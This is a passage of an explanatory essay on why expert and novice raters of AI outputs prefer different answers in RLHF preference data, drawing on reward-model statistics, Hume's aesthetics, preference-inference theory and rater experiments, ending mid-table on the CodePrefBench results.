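# Why expert and novice raters prefer different AI outputs: different skill or different standards

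## Preference data, expert and novice raters, and the explanations of their disagreement

Preference data are records of which of two or more outputs a person judged better. AI developers collect them to train language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and to rank those models. The people who judge the outputs are called raters, annotators or labellers. An expert rater has training or professional practice in the subject of the output, as a doctor does when reading medical advice, and a novice rater has neither.

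Experts and novices often prefer different outputs, and in some studies the gap remains after researchers average many judgements. Novices may share the experts' standards but fail to see which output meets them, or they may see both outputs clearly and apply different standards. Either cause would produce the same choices, but a developer should respond to each differently.

### From comparisons to a trained model

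In a pairwise comparison, a model produces two answers to a prompt, the question or instruction that a user types, and a rater marks a preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual scales. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the rater has to pick a side. Before training, developers often discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the data records only which one seemed better to the rater.

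Nobody can collect a human judgement on every answer a model might give, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how much raters would like an output. Usually this is a language model with a small extra layer that produces a single number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

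Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities. To fit the scores, the training procedure computes the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice in each recorded comparison, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. It then adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty. A confident wrong prediction gets a much larger penalty than a wrong prediction near 50%.

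In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for changing it too much from its starting point. Some related methods skip the separate reward model but still train on human comparisons, and Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that nearly all the same questions about raters apply to them.

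### What the formula assumes about raters

The Bradley-Terry formula has a score for each answer but no term for the rater. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: a single number sums up everything that matters about an answer, preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), and it makes no difference who does the rating. Two raters can still choose differently under this model, but only by chance, because both have the same probability of preferring one answer over the other.

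Suppose 80% of experts choose answer A over answer B, and 35% of novices do. A reward model fitted to the experts alone would put A ahead by 1.39 points, and one fitted to the novices would put B ahead by 0.62. In a pool with equal numbers of each, A wins 57.5% of the comparisons and leads by 0.30, a mild preference that neither group holds. With four novices for every expert, B comes out ahead, so the ranking depends on how many of each group the hiring budget covers.

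The fitting procedure does not detect this. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when comparisons do not fit the formula, training still aims at a definite set of scores, the ones whose predictions are closest to the observed choices, with frequently compared pairs counting most.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed what a reward model learns when a dataset combines different kinds of raters without identifying them. With unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the model ranks each answer by its Borda count, the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. This count does not reflect how much was at stake for each rater. Their example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its customers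 come from high-income families and prefer to read about things other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who needed it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found a similar flattening in real reward models. They trained a Bradley-Terry model on the majority votes in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons with four raters each. On average, the model gave its favoured answer a 79% chance of winning on test pairs where the raters had agreed and an 80% chance where they had split. Training on every individual vote lowered the model's confidence to 67% and 66% respectively, which still did not distinguish the pairs raters agreed on from those they split on.

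### Noise and systematic disagreement

Noise is random error, such as a rater skimming an answer or clicking the wrong button. It cancels out as judgements accumulate. Systematic disagreement is a difference between groups that averaging more judgements does not remove.

When experts favour answer A, novices look like poor judges if 55 of 100 choose it, and somewhat worse if 35 do. With 100 raters, each share has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way, so the 55 could even come from an evenly split population. If 55% and 35% are the true rates among novices at large, a panel of 1,000 measures each rate to within about three points, and a panel of 10,000 to within one. Neither share drifts towards the experts' view as the panel grows. The two results differ in kind because a larger panel makes a majority for A more likely at 55% and less likely at 35%.

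| Novices on the panel | Chance that the majority picks A, if 55% of novices favour it | Chance that the majority picks A, if 35% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 35% |
| 11 | 63% | 15% |
| 101 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | practically zero |

A developer can get a reliable answer by hiring more novices if each one picks the experts' choice 55% of the time, but at 35%, adding novices makes the panel more likely to reject that choice.

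The arithmetic assumes that raters err independently, and it doesn't show why they split. A 55% share may come from raters who all lean weakly towards A, or from two groups with firm and opposite tastes. A 35% share may come from a shared mistake. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that raters' mistakes can be correlated. If an answer has a flaw where no untrained reader would look, nearly all of them miss it, and the data look the same as they would if the raters differed in taste.

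Small panels make it hard to establish even that a disagreement is systematic. In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts rate each comparison. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 comparisons where each pair agreed internally and found that experts and crowd workers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Chance alone could produce that rate. If all four raters picked the better answer 80% of the time and erred independently, the two pairs would choose opposite winners on about 11% of such comparisons. Jha also found that the two experts on a comparison disagreed with each other half the time.

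The opposite error is to dismiss all disagreement as noise. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) reviews research going back to 2015 on annotators who disagree because they interpret the material differently, and on how majority voting removes those differences.

### Kappa and odds ratios

Raw agreement flatters raters, since two people tossing coins would agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

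κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of zero means chance-level agreement, and one means perfect agreement. Two raters who each choose A half the time and agree on 70 of 100 pairs have a kappa of (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. The chance term depends on how often each rater uses each label, which makes kappas from different datasets hard to compare. If both raters choose A on 90% of pairs, chance alone gives 82% agreement, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44, compared with 0.80 if each rater chose A half the time. For graded scales, a weighted version of kappa counts large gaps between two raters more than small ones. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref.

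A low kappa is a defect only when raters should agree. Coyne argues that agreement statistics suit tasks in which raters judge by one standard, not tasks in which they represent a population with varied views.

An odds ratio compares how two groups choose by dividing one group's odds by the other's. The odds of choosing A are the probability of choosing it divided by the probability of not choosing it. If 80% of experts and 35% of novices choose A, their odds are 4 and 0.54, and the odds ratio is about 7.4. A ratio of 1 would mean that the groups choose A equally often. These experts choose A only 2.3 times as often as the novices, although 7.4 is easy to misread as "7.4 times as likely". Researchers accept this risk partly because odds fit the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds. They also compute odds ratios for features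 of an answer, such as how much an added error lowers its odds of being chosen.

### Who the experts and novices are

Studies define experts and novices differently. MultiPref's experts are crowd workers who passed a screening. MT-Bench, the other dataset that Jha examined, compares the benchmark's own authors with recruited experts and includes no novices. In other studies, the experts may be credentialled professionals or working practitioners, and the novices may be patients, general readers or students in their first course.

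These novices lack more than knowledge, and they differ from one another. A crowd worker paid by the task may be in a hurry, for example. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of people labelling texts, separates subject-matter experts, attentive non-experts and crowd workers. The attentive non-experts disagreed with the original expert labels no more than they disagreed among themselves, while crowd workers agreed with one another far less. Experts also disagreed more on texts that divided language models, where agreement between them fell from 93% to 60%. These numbers may not carry over to preference data, because sorting texts into categories is a different task from choosing between answers. Still, some apparent ignorance in crowd data may be lack of care.

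Patients are another kind of novice. They know less medicine than their doctors but more about their own symptoms, and they have to live with the results of the advice. A study that compares patients with doctors varies both knowledge and personal stake, so either could explain a difference between the groups.

### Skill, standards and purpose

A rater's standard is the set of qualities she cares about in an output and how much weight she gives each. According to the skill explanation, experts and novices have the same standard, but novices miss some of the evidence of how well an output meets it. For example, a man buying a used car and the mechanic he brings along both want a car that will last. The buyer likes a shiny car, but changes his mind when the mechanic looks underneath and shows him rust.

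According to the standards explanation, experts and novices would still choose differently if both saw everything relevant. For example, a barista and a customer may both notice that a light roast is sour. The barista thinks it should taste that way, but the customer doesn't want to drink it. Telling the customer more about acidity is unlikely to change their mind.

The purpose explanation is that the groups are answering different questions. A prospective tenant and a fire inspector might choose different flats from the same two because she is asking where she would like to live and he is asking which one people could get out of at night. Each might well agree with the other if they swapped questions. Instructions to raters leave plenty of room for such differences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that "helpful" can mean informative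 to one rater, emotionally supportive to another, and practical to a third.

Differences in skill, standards and purpose all seem to occur in ordinary preference data. Zhang and colleagues assigned reasons to split votes in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and a single disagreement could have several. Length and detail played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, which looks like a difference in standards. In 10% of both, the answers assumed different levels of background in the reader, which is closer to a difference in purpose. Errors and made-up facts, where skill would matter, played a part in 14% and 24% respectively. The researchers inferred these reasons from the answers without questioning the raters, so a rater who seems to have liked the longer answer for its length may instead have missed a mistake in it.

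### Raters with no settled preference

All three explanations assume that the novice has a preference, but she may not have one. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and give a different answer when asked again months later. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both patterns in datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. One rater in PRISM, a collection of scored chatbot conversations, scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and attributed 25 of them to the lack of any real preference. Those 25 are a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings, and the count depends on the researchers' own view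 of which exchanges a person could have a preference about.

Answers of this kind would be harmless if they scattered evenly, but in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, they apparently did not. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Some of that gap could be mechanical, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If novices without a preference fall back on a shared cue such as length or confident tone, their choices will lean in one direction, and averaging will not remove the lean. Asking the same person again can expose an unstable answer, but not a rater who consistently reads "helpful" in an unusual way.

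There is no good reason yet to attribute this inconsistency to novices in particular. Ghafouri and colleagues did not compare novices with experts, and the personal traits they tested explained little of the inconsistency. They note that well-informed people, too, lack stable opinions on questions they have never considered.

### What follows for the choice of raters

If novices disagree with experts because they lack the skill to spot some flaws, a developer can hire experts or give novices the time and tools to find what they miss. Treating the novices' choices as a difference in taste would train the model to produce answers with flaws that are hard to notice.

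If experts and novices disagree because their standards differ, better information won't resolve the disagreement, and someone has to decide whose standard the model should follow. Coaching novices to vote like experts decides in favor of the experts' standard, though it may look like quality control. If raters disagree because they are judging the outputs for different purposes, they need a clearer question or two separate ones. When raters have no preference, their answers should get little weight.

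Coyne ties the choice of raters to their role. If raters supply evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, the developer should pick people in a position to know. If they have authority to decide how a system behaves because they represent the public, they should be a random or representative sample, and their expertise doesn't matter. He advises splitting the rating task into separate dimensions and choosing raters for each. For a health answer, that might mean asking clinicians whether it is safe and a cross-section of patients whether they could follow it.

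## A model of the explanations, and the observations that separate them

Philosophers disagreed about trained and untrained judges long before anyone collected preference data. In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, David Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote* about two kinsmen who give their opinion of a cask of wine. Both call the wine good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

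This is a pure case of the skill explanation. The tasters noticed what other drinkers missed, and the object found in the cask confirmed it. Hume added that their palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, though it would have been harder to convince anyone. Each man missed what his kinsman noticed, so two skilled judges can describe the same wine differently and both be right.

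However, the key shows only that there was iron in the cask, not that a trace of iron makes wine worse. Hume could take the second point for granted because everyone in the story presumably wanted wine without iron. If the other drinkers had liked the metallic taste, finding the key would have given them no reason to change their minds.

Hume thought that the principles of taste are nearly the same in everyone, but that few people can apply them. He gave five marks of a good judge: good sense, delicacy (the ability to pick out small ingredients in a mixture), practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. His standard of taste is the joint verdict of people who have all five. A person without delicacy notices only the coarser qualities of a work, and a person who has compared few works admires trivial ones. On this account, untrained judges mostly go wrong because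 they lack skill.

Hume also allowed for differences in standards. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and some people want concise prose while others want ornament. Hume called such differences blameless and thought that no standard could settle them. He also had a version of the purpose explanation. He wrote that every work has a purpose, so people judging a speech have to put themselves in the position of the audience it was meant to persuade.

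The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes an old objection that the joint verdict is circular if good judges are the people who like the best works and the best works are the ones that good judges like. The five marks break the circle, but somebody then has to decide whether a particular critic is delicate enough or has made the right comparisons. Developers face the same circularity when they screen raters for agreement with existing experts, because the screening guarantees some of the agreement they later observe. Scholars also dispute whether Hume's good judges are perfect critics who never differ or real people who keep some preferences of their own.

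### Whether trained taste matters to anyone else

Jerrold Levinson, a philosopher of art, asked in *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002) why other people should care what trained judges prefer, even if the judges agree. A person who isn't an ideal critic already enjoys certain things, and it isn't obvious why she should give them up for what ideal critics enjoy.

On Levinson's view, as Riggle (2013) presents it in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, a work's value lies in its capacity to give rewarding experiences to ideal critics, the people able to appreciate fully the works that have stood the test of time. Someone who wants those rewards therefore has a reason to train her taste. This is in effect a prediction that she would get more out of the critics' favourites once she could appreciate them. Levinson also saw a drawback, which is that if all ideal critics share their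 preferences, becoming one means losing a taste of one's own. He replied that critics could still choose differently among equally good works, but Riggle doubts that such choices would give anyone a distinctive personality.

Levinson's question is easy to answer for some AI outputs. A patient who liked an answer should care that a doctor found a wrong dose in it. It is much less clear why someone who enjoys rhyming verse should care that poets would have cut the rhymes.

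In *Distinction* (1979), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used surveys of French people's tastes in music, art, food and furniture to argue that taste follows schooling and social class, and that cultivated people use theirs to set themselves apart. If he is right, students learn what to admire along with what to notice. Experts might then agree because they went through the same schools, so their agreement wouldn't show that they perceive more than other people do.

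### Perception, weight and consistency

A small extension of the Bradley-Terry formula describes each rater by how much of each difference between two answers she perceives, how much weight she gives that difference, and how consistently she chooses.

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · Σ w·d))

Here d is the difference the rater perceives between A and B in one quality, such as correctness, and it is positive when A seems better. The weight w is how much she cares about that quality. Σ means adding up w·d over all the qualities, and b is her consistency. A rater with b = 0 picks at random, and one with a very large b nearly always picks A if the sum is positive and B if it is negative.

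In this example, answer A is correct but plain, and answer B is polished but wrong. A's lead in correctness counts as +1 and its deficit in polish as −1. An expert with b = 1 gives correctness a weight of 2 and polish a weight of 1. For her, A is ahead by 2×1 − 1×1 = 1, so she picks it 73% of the time.

Now consider three novices:

- The erratic novice has the expert's weights and perceives everything, but her b is only 0.2. She picks A 55% of the time.
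- The unobservant novice has the expert's weights and consistency but perceives only a fifth of the error. For her, A's lead is 2×0.2 − 1 = −0.6, and she picks it 35% of the time.
- The unbothered novice perceives the whole error but gives correctness a weight of only 0.4. For her, A's lead is 0.4×1 − 1 = −0.6, so she also picks it 35% of the time.

| Rater | Picks A, the correct but plain answer | Picks the correct answer when both are equally polished | Picks the polished answer when both are correct | Picks A after someone points out the error in B |
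|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 73% | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| Erratic novice | 55% | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| Unobservant novice | 35% | 60% | 73% | 73% |
| Unbothered novice | 35% | 60% | 73% | 35% |

A researcher with enough comparisons could pick out the erratic novice, because she is less decisive than the others about polish and still leans towards A. The unobservant and unbothered novices make the same choices until someone points out the error. The formula multiplies the weight by the perceived difference, which gives 2×0.2 for the unobservant novice and 0.4×1 for the unbothered one, so each unit of real correctness adds 0.4 for both of them on every pair. With more choices, the researcher could measure that 0.4 more precisely but still couldn't tell which two numbers produced it.

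If someone points out the error, the unobservant novice perceives all of it instead of a fifth, and she then chooses as the expert does. The unbothered novice already knew about the error, so she stays at 35%.

"A fifth of the error" could also mean that one novice in five fully notices the error. Those who do pick A 73% of the time, as the expert does. The rest think both answers are correct and B is better written, so they pick A 27% of the time. The group as a whole picks A 36% of the time, almost exactly as often as a group in which every novice partly notices the error.

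Researchers can partly separate the two explanations without telling raters anything, by including errors that are impossible to miss. Faced with such an error, the unobservant novice would pick A 73% of the time and the unbothered novice 35%. But this test works only if people care as much about blatant errors as hidden ones, and they may well find blatant ones more irritating.

Consistency is also hard to estimate. Dividing b by five has the same effect as dividing every weight by five, so the erratic novice may be careful but care little which answer wins. Showing her the same pair again would not distinguish carelessness from indifference, because either would make her choices vary.

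The purpose explanation fits the model if a rater's weights depend on the question. A patient might give correctness a weight of 0.4 when asked which answer reassured her, and 2 when asked which she would follow. She would look like the unbothered novice on the first question but not on the second.

### Why behaviour does not determine preferences

In this example, a rater can misjudge correctness only by missing part of an error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider people who might go wrong in any way. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value she puts on each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from her behaviour alone.

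"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because whatever a person values, there is a possible planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway. A rater who picks the polished, wrong answer may value polish and choose well. She may also value correctness and choose as badly as possible, or value nothing and habitually click the output on the right. Since no reward function can be excluded, a machine that acts on its best guess risks at least half the largest possible loss.

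When several explanations fit the same behavior, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this does not help here. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and found three absurd explanations among the simplest. In the first, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. In the second, she wants exactly what she does. In the third, she wants the opposite of everything she does and fails every time. Reversing both the goals and the planner in a sensible explanation also gives a rival that is about as simple.

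A believable account of a person would probably need a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when each one operates. The researchers argue for this informally and present it as a conjecture.

Their poker example resembles the two novices who both pick A 35% of the time. Alice has a full house, a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice stays in the game. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will. These opposite motives lead to the same decision.

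In a footnote, the researchers mention an obvious way to find out, which is to watch Alice when she knows Bob's cards. If she knew he had the winning hand, she would fold if she wanted to save her money and stay in if she wanted to flatter him. Pointing out an error to a rater applies the same idea. The researchers add that interpreting Alice's behaviour this way already assumes a lot about what humans are like.

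Normative assumptions are beliefs about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share many of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational. The model of the expert and the three novices contains several. For example, it assumes that raters never try to choose the worse answer, and that telling them about an error changes what they perceive but not how much they care. Under these assumptions, a rater's choices reveal the product of weight and perception, and observing another choice after she is told about the error separates the two. If hearing about the error also made it seem more important, the unbothered novice would move towards A as well, and a researcher would mistake her for an unobservant one.

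Raters' preferences may depend on their beliefs about what happens next, as well as on information about the two outputs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly prefers the cliff road, while someone who expects it to make mistakes prefers the inland road, even though both want to arrive quickly and safely. The paper's choice formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, but each option's score depends on how well the rater expects the system to act.

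When Dandekar and colleagues influenced these beliefs in human raters beforehand, the raters' preferences changed. Simulations suggested that training usually works best when raters' beliefs are close to what the system can do, and that assuming perfect performance is often a mistake. Something similar could happen with written answers. A doctor who has seen patients misread dosage instructions may reject an answer that a patient, confident of reading it properly, would choose. The two would agree about the text and the value of safety but disagree about how reliably readers would understand the instructions.

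### The lens model equation

Psychologists have a more practical method for taking disagreement apart. It comes from social judgement theory, which Kenneth Hammond and others developed from the ideas of Egon Brunswik to study how people combine several pieces of evidence, or cues, into one judgement. Two judges rate the same large set of outputs on a scale. For each output, the researcher records the cues, such as how correct and how polished it is. She then uses regression to find the weighted sum of cues that best predicts each judge's ratings. The lens model equation, which Ledyard Tucker put in its usual form in 1964, breaks down the correlation between the judges:

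r = G·R1·R2 + C·√(1 − R1²)·√(1 − R2²)

- r is the correlation between the two judges' ratings.
- R1 and R2 show how closely each judge's ratings follow her own weighted sum. A value of 1 means that the cues predict her ratings perfectly.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It equals 1 when the judges weigh the cues in the same proportions.
- C is the correlation between the parts of their ratings that the weighted sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if, for example, both judges like a friendly tone that the researcher didn't record.

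Suppose correctness and polish vary independently and by the same amount across a set of outputs. The expert gives correctness a weight of 2 and polish a weight of 1, and her R1 is 0.9. The unbothered novice gives them weights of 0.4 and 1 and is just as consistent, so R2 is also 0.9. G is then (2×0.4 + 1×1) / (√5 × √1.16), or about 0.75. If C is zero, the judges' ratings correlate at 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.6.

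An erratic novice with the expert's weights has G = 1. If her R2 is 0.67, her correlation with the expert is 1 × 0.9 × 0.67, or about 0.6. Both novices have about the same overall correlation with the expert, but the equation distinguishes them because one has a low G and the other a low R2. If the expert and the erratic novice both liked some unrecorded feature, giving a C of 0.3, their correlation would rise by 0.1.

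The equation does not distinguish the unbothered novice from the unobservant one, because the researcher's cue is how correct each output is, not how correct it looked to the judge. The unobservant novice's ratings rise by only 0.4 for each unit of actual correctness, so the regression gives her a weight of 0.4 and a G of 0.75, as if she didn't care about correctness. If she misses most errors but reacts strongly to the few she catches, her ratings also become harder to predict, so her R2 falls and some of her ignorance looks like inconsistency.

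A researcher could get around this by asking judges to mark every error they find and using the marked errors as the cue. The regression would then show how strongly each judge reacts to the errors she noticed. The unobservant novice would react as strongly as the expert.

The same breakdown applies to disagreement between experts. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites Mumpower and Stewart (1996) for the point that qualified raters differ systematically in how they define a problem, interpret evidence and apply values. Those differences correspond fairly well to purpose, skill and standards.

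### Whether there are weights to find

Both the choice formula and the lens model equation treat a rater's weights as fixed. Ghafouri and colleagues, who found raters contradicting their own scores, question whether many raters have such weights at all. They divide responses into four types and propose a different treatment for each:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no preference. Developers should discard it or give it little weight.
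- A constructed preference, formed on the spot, contains some information, but developers should interpret it cautiously and design better questions.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater misunderstanding the task. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference is suitable for training a model.

The researchers propose telling these apart by asking for the same judgement in different ways. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reorder the options, or use several items that involve the same value. Large changes when an item is repeated suggest a non-attitude, and large changes after rewording suggest a constructed preference.

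They applied the first two checks to existing data by looking for pairs of near-identical items that one person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found such gaps in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). Some of the PluriHarms pairs differed somewhat in meaning, so raters may have had good reason for some of those gaps.

The researchers attributed some PRISM cases to the lack of any preference and another 14 to constructed preferences. For example, one rater gave scores of 87 and 54 on different occasions to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like mistakes. In one, a rater gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message.

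PluriHarms examined seven pairs of prompts in detail. In three pairs, the prompts had the same meaning in different words. A rater's two scores for these pairs were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated a request to override a reactor's boron controls at 100 and a rewording of it at zero. In each of the other four pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful, but in 8% of responses the rater scored the other prompt more than 15 points higher. Seven pairs is a small sample for estimating how common such inconsistencies are.

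This kind of inconsistency can affect what a model learns. Removing the least consistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers don't yet know whether removing those raters would produce a better reward model.

In the choice formula, a rater with no preference has a b near zero for that item, and a rater with a constructed preference has weights that shift with the wording. If either case is more common among novices than experts, the groups will differ for reasons other than missed errors or settled tastes, so a researcher should check that raters are consistent before asking why the groups disagree.

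But passing the check doesn't answer that question, because the unobservant novice and the unbothered one would both give steady answers. A rater with an unusual but consistent reading of "helpful" would pass too. To find such a rater, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they read the criteria, or testing statistically whether an item works differently in different groups.

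### Tests that separate the explanations

**An answer key.** If an answer key shows that B contains an error, the experts had a real reason to prefer A, not just a professional fashion. The key does not show why the novices chose B, but researchers can find out by asking them which answer is correct as well as which one they prefer. Novices who noticed the error but didn't mind it would correctly name A and still prefer B, while those who missed it would often get the correctness question wrong. This test is of little use for fiction, because much of what matters there has no answer key.

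**Informing the rater.** Researchers can point out the flaw and ask the rater to choose again. Hume expected this to work on many people, who have only a faint sense of beauty on their own but can enjoy a fine detail once someone points it out. In the example, unobservant novices would go from picking A 35% of the time to 73%, while unbothered novices would stay at 35%. A group with equal numbers of each would reach 54%.

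Some of that movement might be politeness, since people tend to go along with a researcher who tells them an answer is wrong. One safeguard is to tell some raters about an invented flaw. If they abandon an answer as readily over an invented flaw as over a real one, they are deferring to the researcher. It also helps to inform both experts and novices, because experts miss things too. A doctor might change her choice on learning that most patients misunderstood the answer she preferred.

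To test whether experts and novices judge outputs for different purposes, researchers have to ask both groups the same narrow question, such as "which answer would be safer to follow?", and see whether the gap between their preferences closes. Telling raters about flaws in the outputs will not settle this.

**Training.** Hume thought that practice sharpens perception, so if novices lack only skill, their choices should approach the experts' as they learn. But a course that teaches people to find errors usually also teaches them that errors matter, and Bourdieu would expect it to pass on the teachers' tastes as well. Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, argues that refining one's taste also changes one's character, so we are unlikely to know reliably how an ideal version of ourselves would respond to a work. When a student's preferences change over three years of study, the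 cause may be sharper perception or different standards. A cleaner experiment would train novices only to detect errors, with feedback from an answer key and none about which output to prefer, and then test whether their preferences changed.

**Stated reasons.** Asking raters to explain their choices takes little effort, and some explanations are very informative. A novice who writes "B has a mistake in it, but I could follow it" saw the error and accepted it, while one who praises B for its accuracy missed it. Many comments will be vaguer. Hume noticed that everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing, but that critics stop agreeing when they turn to particular works. Likewise, a doctor and a patient may both say they chose the "clearer" answer and mean different things. A rater who formed her preference on the spot may also give a reason that had little to do with it.

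**Agreement within each group.** If each rater chooses independently, two of the experts in the example agree on the pair 61% of the time, and two unobservant novices agree 54% of the time. An expert and an unobservant novice agree only 43% of the time. When people agree more within groups than between them, the groups differ systematically. Erratic novices agree with one another on barely half of their choices, and with experts slightly more often. Unbothered novices have the same figures as unobservant ones, because raters who miss the same things agree as often as raters who share a taste.

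Agreement among the experts is equally important, because when experts are as divided as those in MultiPref, there may be no shared expert preference that novices could fail to recognize.

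## Experiments in which the errors are known

When researchers know where the errors are, they can measure how many raters miss. Some researchers plant errors in correct outputs, and others run AI-written programs to see which ones work. In medicine, they usually have to rely on a panel of doctors to identify the errors. Raters then either look for the errors or judge the outputs without knowing that there are any. If novices miss an error, that doesn't show whether they would have minded it if they had noticed it.

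### How much raters miss

For *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) needed people who could check long summaries against their sources, so they tested applicants on summaries of science fiction stories from a collection that averages about 5,200 words per story. They altered half the clauses in the test by negating them or swapping one name for another, and checked by hand that the story no longer supported them. Applicants marked each highlighted clause as supported or unsupported, so guessing would give a score of 50%.

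Crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, scored 62%, although all of them held the site's "Master's" qualification. Freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90%. If raters guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, the crowd workers knew it for 24% of the clauses and the freelancers for 80%. The freelancers also agreed with one another much more, with a kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.15 for the crowd workers.

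If crowd workers made errors independently, a majority vote of 27 of them would be right about as often as one freelancer, but it would require paying all 27 to read the same story.

It isn't clear that the freelancers were more skilled at spotting errors. Anyone who has read the story can notice that a summary has confused two characters, so the test may mostly measure patience. In a later experiment, Krishna and colleagues highlighted the sentences that freelancers needed to check, and accuracy hardly changed (93% without highlights and 92% with them). Almost all the freelancers they questioned said they had to read the whole document anyway, which crowd workers paid by the task have a reason to avoid.

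Patience is less likely to be enough to find errors in mathematics. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock recorded the eye movements of beginning undergraduates and research mathematicians as they decided whether short arguments were valid proofs. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features, such as formulas, while the mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often.

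This difference matters because an error in a proof may not be in any single line. Suppose one line is a² = b² and the next is a = b. Both lines look fine, but the second doesn't follow from the first, because a could equal −b. Proofs often leave out the reason why one line follows from another. The mathematicians often looked back at earlier lines, and Inglis and Alcock took this to mean that they were working out the missing reasons. If so, some students miss errors because they don't check whether each line follows from the ones before it.

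Eye movements don't reveal what people conclude. Inglis and Alcock also found that the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a short argument was valid. Some may have disagreed about how much a proof can leave out, which would be a difference in standards. So even in mathematics, an expert's verdict can be a poor substitute for an answer key.

### Programs that pass or fail

Researchers can often get an answer key for computer programs without asking anyone's opinion. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CodePrefBench, a collection of paired programs. In 660 pairs, one program passes a thorough set of tests and the other fails. In 352 pairs, one program needs fewer processor instructions. In 207 pairs, an automatic checker found a security hole in only one program.

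Eighteen software developers judged the pairs, with three developers judging each pair. Almost all had more than two years of programming experience, and two-thirds had computer science degrees. Each judgement took nearly eight minutes on average.

By majority vote, the developers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. These scores count an undecided pair as half right, which hides a large difference between the three tasks. The table shows the undecided pairs separately, using the shares Liu and colleagues report.

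| Question | Chose the better program | Undecided | Chose the worse program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is correct? | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Which is faster? | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
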